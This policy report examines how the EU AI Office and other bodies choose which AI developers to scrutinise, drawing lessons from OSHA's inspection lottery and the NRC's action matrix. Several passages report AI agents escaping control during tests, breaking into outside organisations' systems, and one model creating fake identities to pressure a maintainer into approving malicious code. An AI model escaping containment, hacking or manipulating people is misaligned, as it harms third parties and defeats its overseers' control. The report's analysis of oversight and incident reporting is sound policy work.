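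In May, an official could have decided that OpenAI was worth watching based on its compute or the abilities of its earlier models. But the official would have needed access to OpenAI's internal tests to notice the notes.

### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By 11 September the Commission had taken a harder tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was time for these providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, KIberblick reports.

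In early October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. The news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) covered the questions on 9 October, and Virkkunen discussed the office's requests at a summit in Dublin a few days later. The office had first considered documents the two companies had provided voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article.

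*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These may be a separate set of questions sent in November or a fuller account of the October ones. Stanciuc, writing on 6 December, mentions only requests in October.

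These questions were much closer to the problem than those the Commission asked in August, which were mainly about theft, outside evaluators and monitoring after release. An agent that escapes during a company's own tests doesn't fit well under any of those topics, although protection against theft by an AI comes close.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could start that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Even if it opens proceedings soon, a fine could still be far off. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, four months after the duties for the largest platforms took effect, but didn't fine the company until two years later.

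#### Whether the Act covers the incidents

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this view, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale or use. But this duty may not cover a model that the company hasn't yet put on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents ran on new versions of a model that was already on sale.

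If the exemption applies, the AI Office could still use an incident to decide whom to examine next, but it couldn't fine the company for the incident itself. To impose a fine, it would have to find a violation connected with a released model, such as a late incident report or weak security.

By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to KIberblick. Nothing suggests that the AI Office ordered these tests. The results could help the Office decide whether to start its own evaluation, which it would need before ordering the companies to reduce a systemic risk.

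### How problems reach the AI Office

The AI Office has several sources of information besides its own questions, but most are poorly suited to finding problems inside a developer.

| Source | Who can use it | What it covers | Can it be anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | The provider's own incidents | No |
| Complaint from a downstream firm | Companies that build products on someone else's model | The duties of model providers | No |
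| Public complaint | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not the duties of model providers | No |
| Whistleblower report | People with a professional connection to a developer | Harmful practices and breaches of the Act | Yes |
| Qualified alert | The Scientific Panel | Models that may pose a systemic risk | No |

#### Incident reports

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the Austrian wiki. Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

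It is also unclear how promptly the Commission learned of the Hugging Face break-in. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of it under the AI Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". OpenAI may have notified the EU only after publishing the post, or Benifei may not have known about the notice.

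The arrival time of an incident report shows whether the developer filed it before or after the news came out. The Commission could publish these times without revealing technical details of the incidents.

#### Complaints

Members of the public can complain about AI systems, such as chatbots, but not about whether a company meets its duties as a model provider, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. Someone who suspected a developer of hiding incidents would therefore have to report it another way.

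Downstream firms, which build their products on another company's model, can complain about suspected breaches of those duties through a separate channel. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them to explain their case, provide evidence where possible and identify themselves. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a firm whose business depends on one supplier may still hesitate to complain. Downstream firms are well placed to notice missing documentation or a faulty product, but they can't see the developer's internal tests.

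#### Whistleblowers

Insiders can see those tests, and in late November 2025 the AI Office launched a whistleblower tool for employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can anonymously send documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

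For its first eight months, the tool came without the Act's legal protection against retaliation, which began in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Whistleblowers may also find it hard to stay anonymous, because only a few people may know about a particular test. Still, the tool is the main official channel through which the AI Office could hear about an incident that a developer has decided not to report and that has harmed nobody outside the company.

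#### Scientific Panel alerts

The Scientific Panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to the European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Sending an alert requires a majority of the panel's members, but the panel can also make a reasoned request for the Commission to question a provider when the panel needs information for its work. This makes a majority easier to reach, because an expert with a suspicion could first ask the panel to seek evidence instead of asking colleagues to endorse an alert without it.

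### Track record and the incentive to stay silent

An incident is good evidence that something has gone wrong, so a developer's track record is a sensible criterion. The AI Office was right to ask more about a break-in by hundreds of agents than about an incomplete training-data summary. But a developer's known record depends on how many incidents it has, how carefully it looks for them and how many it reports.

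Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents in a year and reports 8 of them, while another has 20 and reports 2. An oversight body that ranks companies by number of reports would examine the safer and more honest company first. The second developer might have underreported without lying, since a company with poor monitoring may never notice what its agents did.

Public disclosures may leave out a large share of incidents. If the allegations in California's lawsuit are accurate, OpenAI publicly disclosed at most a third of the times it lost control of agents in testing.

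Scrutiny also changes what developers report. A company deciding whether to report an incident can compare the cost of reporting it with the expected cost of hiding it. Let R be the cost of reporting, p the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, S the cost of the scrutiny that would follow, and F the penalty for having hidden it. Reporting is cheaper if

R < p × (S + F)

which means that the penalty has to be larger than R/p − S.

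The table uses invented costs. Scrutiny costs the company €10 million in staff time, legal fees and bad publicity. Reporting an incident leads to the same scrutiny, but it costs half as much if the oversight body gives credit for openness.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Cost of reporting it | Penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €10 million | More than €40 million |
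| 50% | €10 million | More than €10 million |
| 20% | €5 million | More than €15 million |
| 50% | €5 million | Any penalty |

A duty to report incidents works mainly through the penalty for breaking it. The AI Act imposes such a duty, with a maximum fine of €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, well above every figure in the table, but only €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million. If only one hidden incident in five came out, even the maximum fine wouldn't make reporting cheaper than hiding an incident for the smaller company. The duty also covers only providers of models with systemic risk, so many smaller developers don't have to report at all.

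#### Credit for disclosure

The Commission already rewards disclosure in competition law, where the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid a fine entirely. The AI Act has no equivalent. When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious and long-lasting the violation was and whether the provider made commitments, but the Act doesn't specifically mention self-reporting. The Commission could still announce lower fines for companies that report violations promptly and fully.

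Credit for promptly reporting an incident should reduce a developer's penalties and paperwork, but it should not affect whether officials investigate. A model that made a dangerous escape is still dangerous after the company reports it. If a report guaranteed no investigation, developers could use reports to avoid scrutiny.

An oversight body can also make its ranking fairer by recording how it learned of each incident. An incident should count less against a developer that reports it promptly than if a victim or journalist discovers it. On that basis, OpenAI's record is worse than in a simple count of incidents, because Hugging Face discovered one attack and outside researchers made another public four months after it happened. Anthropic disclosed its model's attacks on three organisations, yet it faces the same questions as OpenAI and possibly the same kind of investigation. Other developers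 will probably notice if the Commission treats the two companies alike.

The August requests partly counteracted the incentive to stay silent, because companies that hadn't engaged with the AI Office were the most likely to get a letter. The office could likewise question developers that report no incidents. A developer that tests thousands of agents and reports nothing for a year might be unusually careful, but it could also have weak monitoring or be hiding something. Asking how it looks for incidents would take little effort, and other silent companies would have reason to expect the same question.

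#### Outside checks

Outside checks make a hidden incident more likely to be discovered, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter hiding one. They also help when developers fail to notice their own incidents, which neither fines nor credit can do.

In November 2026 signatories to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories included the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for instance about training compute and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

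Their complaint is largely justified. A provider estimates its own compute, runs its own safety tests and decides whether an event is serious enough to report. An information request gets another declaration from the same company, although the threat of a fine for misleading answers makes it more reliable than a voluntary one. In its October requests, the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which shows how much it depends on companies' own accounts.

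The AI Office has far too little capacity to verify every claim, but it could check a few in depth. It could compare a developer's declared compute with a cloud company's records, or have an independent expert repeat one of the developer's tests. To check incident reporting, it could request the activity logs from a sample of agent tests and look for escapes that the developer hadn't reported. This last check has the least certain legal basis, since the logs come from the kind of pre-release testing that the Act may exempt.

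## What workplace and nuclear inspectors learned about targeting

The oldest AI oversight body is three years old, but two American agencies have been choosing whom to inspect for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can visit only a small fraction of the workplaces it oversees. For years it chose partly at random, which later let economists measure the effects of its inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects every commercial reactor and adds inspections where it finds problems.

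### OSHA's inspection lottery

OSHA has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014 its largest inspection programme was Site-Specific Targeting. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries in the previous calendar year. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 for all private employers.

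Most of OSHA's 81 area offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists. Each office entered the number of inspections it could manage into a computer program, which picked that many workplaces at random. An office started on its secondary list only after it finished the primary one. This process therefore divided similarly dangerous workplaces into two groups purely by chance.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared workplaces on the 2001 to 2010 lists that the program chose for inspection with those it didn't. After exclusions, there were 6,977 cases in the first group and 9,164 in the second. Being chosen reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by about 3.5% over the year of selection and the next four.

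Comparing the chosen workplaces with the others understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were not inspected in those years, while more than a quarter of the others were, after appearing on a later list. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They value the prevented injuries at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

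Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, is more cautious. Its *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The 0.8 figure is lower than 2.4 partly because it ignores later inspections of workplaces that lost the lottery.

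Other studies have had mixed results. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones, and found a 9.4% fall in injury rates. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reported on a separate trial of 2,520 workplaces for the US Department of Labor, which found no statistically significant effect. But that trial was too small to detect a 9% fall, and could rule out only reductions of more than 40%. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, though the number prevented could be well below 2.4.

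### Choosing by risk and by effect

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently. They used machine learning to predict each workplace's future injuries and the effect of inspecting it, based on its size, industry, location, and past inspections and injuries.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
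|---|---|
| Highest injury rate two years earlier (the actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries in the past four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the best method would have spared up to 16,000 more workers an injury over the decade. But a simple four-year record achieves three-quarters of the improvement without machine learning, and it is easier to explain to an employer who wants to know why an inspector has come.

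One year's injury rate is a poor guide to which workplaces to inspect because it varies a lot by chance. Conversable Economist gives the example of a firm that has one bad episode every 20 years and quickly corrects the cause. In that year it could top OSHA's list, although an inspection would achieve little. A firm with many injuries over four years is more likely to have a lasting problem.

Choosing workplaces by their number of injuries instead of their injury rate probably helps too, because large workplaces have more injuries to prevent. Suppose an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at any workplace. A factory with 1,000 workers and 5 injuries per 100 workers has 50 injuries a year, so an inspection prevents 4.5. A workshop with 50 workers and a much higher rate of 13 per 100 has 6.5 injuries a year, so an inspection prevents about 0.6.

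In reality the percentage also varies, so inspecting the riskiest workplace doesn't always do the most good. The table shows three invented workplaces.

| Workplace | Injuries expected without an inspection | Share an inspection would prevent | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Warehouse | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Bakery | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |

If OSHA has time for two inspections, it prevents 2.8 injuries by visiting the sites with the highest risk, the foundry and the warehouse. It prevents 4.2 by visiting the sites where inspections have the most effect, the warehouse and the bakery. An inspection may prevent fewer injuries at the foundry than at the bakery because the foundry's managers have already fixed everything an inspector would notice, and the remaining injuries come from work that is dangerous however carefully people do it. The managers may also ignore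 inspectors. The bakery might have a hazard that is easy to fix, such as a mixer without a guard.

In OSHA's data, choosing workplaces by their predicted injuries worked about as well as choosing them by the predicted effect of an inspection. When Johnson and colleagues tried both methods on the lists from 2007 to 2010, the first prevented slightly more injuries, but the difference was within the margin of error. A likely reason is that effects are harder to predict than injuries. OSHA eventually learns how many injuries a workplace had, but it can never observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. An agency that can estimate risk well therefore loses little by choosing workplaces by risk, unless it has a specific reason to think an inspection would be pointless.

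The researchers also looked for signs that the threat of inspection improves safety. A workplace just above the cut-off for the primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it. But workplaces just above the cut-off that weren't inspected did not become safer than those just below it, as they should have if the threat worked. This is weak evidence against deterrence in general, because OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The researchers also found no employers adjusting their figures to stay under the cut-off, probably because it changed most years and applied to injury rates from two years earlier.

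#### OSHA's current rule

OSHA revived the programme in 2018. Its latest rule, OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), took effect in May 2025 and runs for two years. Inspectors now choose from four groups:

- workplaces with high injury rates in 2023
- workplaces whose rates rose every year from 2021 to 2023 and were at least twice the national average in 2022
- a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check their data
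- a random sample of workplaces that failed to report

Because employers report their own injuries, they could avoid inspection by reporting few or none. OSHA makes this harder by also inspecting random samples of workplaces that report low injury rates or don't report at all. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform found that choosing by injury rate alone sent OSHA to many fully compliant firms, which he called "sheep in wolves' clothing", and missed dangerous firms that underreported injuries or hadn't yet had a bad accident.

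Software still picks workplaces at random, in batches of 5 to 50. An office has to finish each batch before starting another, so local officials can't quietly skip an awkward case.

The main list still relies on a single year's rate, although the 2023 study suggests that a longer record would work much better. As evidence that the programme works, OSHA cites the fact that inspectors find more violations per visit than in its other planned inspections outside construction, but finding violations is a different goal from preventing injuries. Conversable Economist describes the same problem at the American tax authority, which audits many low-income people because their mistakes are easy to prove. Auditing ten very rich people might find nothing wrong in nine cases and recover $500,000 in the tenth. The AI Office's August letters about missing training-data summaries also dealt with a failing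 that is easy to prove.

Site-Specific Targeting is also much smaller than it was. It produced 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, while OSHA carried out 17,170 planned inspections of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*. OSHA has since lost inspectors and did fewer inspections in 2025.

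### The reactor action matrix

Choosing what to inspect is much easier for the NRC, because the US has fewer than a hundred commercial reactors. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, every reactor gets a minimum, or "baseline", programme of inspections. Two resident inspectors work at each plant, and specialists visit from regional offices. Plant owners also report nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

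The NRC grades the indicators and its inspectors' findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low, yellow moderate and red high. The colours determine a reactor's column in a table called the action matrix, and the column determines how much extra scrutiny the reactor gets. The version of the matrix below combines the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) with Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024).

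| Column | Name | Typical reason | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | Everything is green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | Regulatory response | A white result | The regional office inspects further to find the cause |
| 3 | Degraded performance | A yellow result | The regional office inspects more widely |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Serious problems in several safety areas, or in one area for a long time | Headquarters becomes involved |
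| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer considers the plant's performance acceptable | Headquarters can order a shutdown |

A reactor can't leave its column just by having a good quarter. If a poor indicator returns to green before inspectors finish investigating the cause, the NRC records a finding of the indicator's previous colour, which keeps the reactor in the same column.

Palo Verde, a plant with three reactors in Arizona, moved through most of the columns in the 2000s. When its results first worsened, its owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group that often criticises the NRC. The plant's move to Column 2 brought extra inspections, which found several more problems. In 2005 the NRC issued a yellow finding because the owner had left air in pipes that were supposed to carry emergency cooling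 water, and this moved the plant to Column 3. A backup generator at one of the reactors failed in 2006, and the resulting white finding put that reactor in Column 4. The owner replaced the plant's senior managers, and in 2009 the NRC returned Palo Verde to routine oversight.

The owner's explanation was reasonable at first, since one bad result can be bad luck. The matrix let the NRC test that explanation with modest effort, because a white result leads only to a limited inspection. The NRC applied heavier scrutiny after that inspection and later events had shown a pattern.

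The NRC can depart from the matrix, but its executive director has to approve each exception and inform the commissioners. The NRC lists 23 exceptions since 2000. In February 2015, for example, it moved the Monticello plant in Minnesota to Column 2, although the rules called for Column 4. Outsiders can therefore see when officials use their discretion. They can't see this for the American threshold for covered frontier models, because both the threshold and the decisions are secret.

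### Davis-Besse

For several years, cooling water leaked through cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which ate through the lid's thick steel until only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

By late 2001 NRC staff had good reason to suspect that Davis-Besse had cracks, because some had already been found at similar plants. According to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, the agency prepared an order for the plant to shut down by 31 December for an inspection. The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. Workers discovered the hole in March. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's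 audit agency, the GAO, calls it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Davis-Besse had been in Column 1. All its ratings for the first quarter of 2002 were green, and the NRC believed it was the best-performing plant in the Midwest, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) points out that the NRC announced in April that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top plants on the same day it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety.

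A green rating meant that nobody had found a significant problem, though one could still exist. Counting unexpected shutdowns, for example, wouldn't detect a lid that was slowly corroding while the reactor ran normally. An NRC task force gave several reasons why the damage had gone unnoticed for so long. The plant hadn't paid enough attention to safety issues. The plant, the industry and the NRC hadn't adequately studied experience at other reactors. The NRC's assessment of the plant had also left out some of the information available to it (NRC).

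The task force made 51 recommendations. The NRC gave Davis-Besse a red finding and set up a special panel to supervise it, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. In 2003 the agency ordered similar plants to inspect their reactor lids. GAO still thought the response insufficient, but the NRC (2004) called a draft of GAO's report unbalanced and rejected two of its recommendations.

From 2006 the NRC paid more attention to safety culture, meaning how seriously a plant's managers and workers take safety. Under the current rules, the NRC identifies a "theme" if a plant has at least 20 findings in a year related to human performance, or at least 12 related to how it identifies and fixes problems. A theme that appears in three assessment letters in a row becomes a formal issue. Where employees may be afraid to raise concerns, a single finding can be enough. The NRC could use these counts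 to spot a careless plant before it has an accident, even if each finding is green.

### Cuts to reactor inspections

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce unnecessary burdens in reactor oversight and concentrate on credible risks. Congress had already asked for more efficient oversight in the 2024 ADVANCE Act. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved changes to reactor oversight that Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes as the most substantial since 2000. Baseline inspection hours will fall by 38% and security inspections by about half. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plant operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while the NRC observes.

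The resident inspectors will stay. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts to inspection hours by pointing to improved performance since 2000 and to areas where inspectors spend much time and find little. That could mean the inspections are unnecessary, but plants may perform well in those areas because they expect inspectors to check them. The NRC could test this by keeping the old hours at a few randomly chosen plants and comparing the results, although with so few reactors and findings this would take years.

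Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance. This saves paperwork, but the NRC looks for patterns by counting such findings. Unless the NRC lowers its thresholds of 20 and 12, a plant with the same underlying problems will be less likely to reach either one.

The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, warned in July that the wider overhaul of the NRC must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence. The two AI institutes have no minimum level of scrutiny to cut, but the NRC's experience suggests that even an established minimum is vulnerable to cuts after a long period without accidents.

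### What carries over to AI

#### Track records

OSHA can predict injuries well because it has data on many of them. Workplaces in the study averaged more than four serious injuries a year, and the researchers' predictions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in injuries between workplaces. By contrast, there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and each has few serious incidents.

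Suppose one organisation is twice as dangerous as another, and incidents at each happen independently at a steady average rate. The number of incidents in any period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The table shows the chance that the more dangerous organisation has more incidents on its record.

| Comparison | Average incidents per year | Length of record | Chance that the more dangerous one has the worse record |
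|---|---|---|---|
| Two workplaces | 5 and 10 | 1 year | 88% |
| Two AI developers | 0.5 and 1 | 1 year | 47% |
| Two AI developers | 0.5 and 1 | 4 years | 73% |
| Two AI developers | 0.5 and 1 | 10 years | 88% |

After one year, the developers' records are equal 35% of the time, and the safer developer has the worse record 18% of the time. An oversight body would need ten years of records to compare the developers as reliably as OSHA can compare the two workplaces after one year.

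By then the records would describe models that nobody uses. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released Mythos 5 by mid-June. A reactor, by contrast, can have similar problems for years. Oconee 1 in South Carolina was outside Column 1 for 67.5% of the quarters that the Union of Concerned Scientists examined.

A developer's record may be a better guide to the company than to its next model, since security practices and attitudes to disclosure change more slowly than models do. An oversight body can also get more data by counting smaller incidents. OSHA ranks workplaces by injuries instead of deaths for a similar reason. If California's complaint is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, such events are common enough to use for comparing companies, provided that every company counts them the same way. OSHA audits a random sample of employers'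 injury logs and fines employers that misreport. No AI oversight body is known to do this with developers' incident logs.

#### A minimum check for everyone

The NRC's baseline inspections are easier to copy than OSHA's use of statistics, because they suit a small industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, far fewer than the number of reactors. An office that couldn't test every model could still visit each of these companies once a year and ask the same questions about security, internal testing and incidents. Prime Minister Burnham has suggested that experts might work inside AI companies, much as the NRC's resident inspectors work at nuclear plants.

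Davis-Besse also had resident inspectors, so stationing inspectors on site isn't enough. The important clue was cracking at other plants. When one developer's agents escape from a test, an oversight body should ask every developer with similar agents how it contains them, not just the company in the news. The AI Office instead sent its October questions to the two companies in the news.

The action matrix also depends on knowing which results are bad. The NRC has decades of engineering knowledge to help decide whether a fault is white or yellow. The UK institute's three tiers of testing also raise scrutiny in steps, but nobody has comparable experience with what a particular score on a hacking test means in practice.

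#### A random share

A lottery among AI developers couldn't measure the effect of scrutiny, since even with more than 16,000 cases, Johnson and colleagues' main result was uncertain. But random checks could catch some models that other criteria miss and make it harder for a developer to be sure of avoiding scrutiny.

Suppose again that developers release 40 models in a year and an oversight body has time for 8 deep evaluations. It chooses 7 models by judgement and picks the last by lottery from the other 33, two of which are dangerous. The lottery has a 6% chance of picking a dangerous model. If the body instead spends that time on light tests of ten of the 33 models, chosen at random, it has a 52% chance of testing at least one dangerous model. Light tests can miss dangers, so the body would have to follow up anything odd, but for a small office they are a better use of the time set aside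 for random checks.

A safety institute needs developers' consent, so it could ask its partners to accept random checks before anyone knows which model will be selected.

#### Where scrutiny can still change something

AI oversight bodies don't have enough data to predict the effect of scrutiny statistically, but they can often judge whether a developer is still able to act on what testers find. If one of two equally dangerous models is unreleased and the other can already be downloaded, testing the unreleased one can do more good because its developer can still fix or delay it.

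This reasoning can go wrong if an oversight body applies it to developers' attitudes. A company that ignores every recommendation would rank low because testing its models changes nothing, so it would be rewarded with less scrutiny. Safety institutes can do little about this except publish their findings. The AI Office, as a regulator, can order changes and impose fines, so its scrutiny may have the most effect on a stubborn developer with a dangerous model.

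## One group of developers under each criterion

Suppose that in December 2026 an oversight body can examine three developers in depth and has eight candidates: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Character.AI. It has to choose using public information.

### What outsiders know

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025 and has figures for only four of the eight. DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to work out a fifth figure.

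Most of the capability scores come from *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and combines the results in an "Intelligence Index". The programmer Simon Willison reported DeepSeek's score in August.

Data on user numbers is scarcer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's user count at around one billion. Google and Meta have built AI into services that billions of people use, but someone who sees an AI summary above some search results isn't a user in the same sense as someone who talks to ChatGPT every day.

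Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company publish their revenue, though most of it has little to do with AI models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives revenue growth rates for the two leading AI companies, but not the amounts.

| Developer | Largest training run with an estimate (FLOP) | Capability score, July–August 2026 | Users | Revenue | Incidents and enforcement |
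|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) | 56 (Claude Opus 4.8) | Unknown | Growing about tenfold a year | A model attacked three organisations during tests; EU questions |
| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5, low precision) | 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | About 1 billion | Growing three- to fourfold a year | Hugging Face break-in; state lawsuits; EU and FTC questions |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, low precision) | No figure | Not comparable | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Settled lawsuits with Character.AI; FTC questions |
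| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary) | 51 (Muse Spark 1.1) | Not comparable | About $200 billion | Link to a hacking incident; FTC questions |
| Amazon | No estimate | No figure | Unknown | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None known involving its models |
| Moonshot | No estimate | 57 (Kimi K3) | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 (V3) | 53 (V4 Pro) | Unknown | Unknown | US tests found its models easy to hijack |
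| Character.AI | No estimate | No figure | About 20 million (2025) | Below $500 million | Lawsuits over two deaths; FTC questions; bankruptcy |

### Who gets the three places

The capability scores need an update, because most of these companies have released better models since the summer. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The selection below uses that order.

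It also includes a company's total computing capacity, which suits regulating companies instead of models. Epoch AI measures this capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic and 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory.

| Criterion | The three it selects | Whom it leaves out |
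|---|---|---|
| Compute of largest known training run | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Google, very narrowly |
| Total computing capacity | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Meta, narrowly |
| Revenue of the whole company | Amazon, Google, Meta | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Users | OpenAI, probably Google and Meta | Character.AI, despite its young users |
| Capability score, November | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Moonshot, which was third in July |
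| Track record | OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI | Meta |

OpenAI is on five of the six lists, Anthropic and Google are on four, and Meta is on three. Amazon and Character.AI are on one each, and the two Chinese developers are on none.

Four of the six criteria measure size in some way, so counting each list as a separate vote would credit a large company several times for the same thing. A body that added up the lists would choose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That may well be the right choice, but the total would make it look better supported than it is.

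The revenue list is the most certain of the six and probably the least useful. It includes Amazon because of its revenue from selling groceries and renting out servers, and it omits both companies whose agents broke into other organisations' computers. SB 53 avoids this problem because it uses revenue only to sort companies that have already met a compute test.

Both safety institutes tested models from Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2026, but neither company is included here. The UK institute selected leading open-weight models, and the American centre selected Chinese ones. Neither basis for selection is among the six criteria, so an overall ranking of companies poorly describes what the institutes do.

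The track-record list depends more on judgement than the other lists do. Character.AI is on it because of the lawsuits over two deaths. A body that cared only about hacking would give that place to Meta. Anthropic's record also includes an incident from a test the UK institute was running. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic said its model Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. A developer that lets outsiders test its models will have more such incidents on its record than one that refuses.

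### How far the missing data matters

The training compute figures in the table are imprecise. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing the model above the EU's threshold. The estimates for OpenAI, Meta and Google are within 30% of one another, which is too close to rank the three developers reliably.

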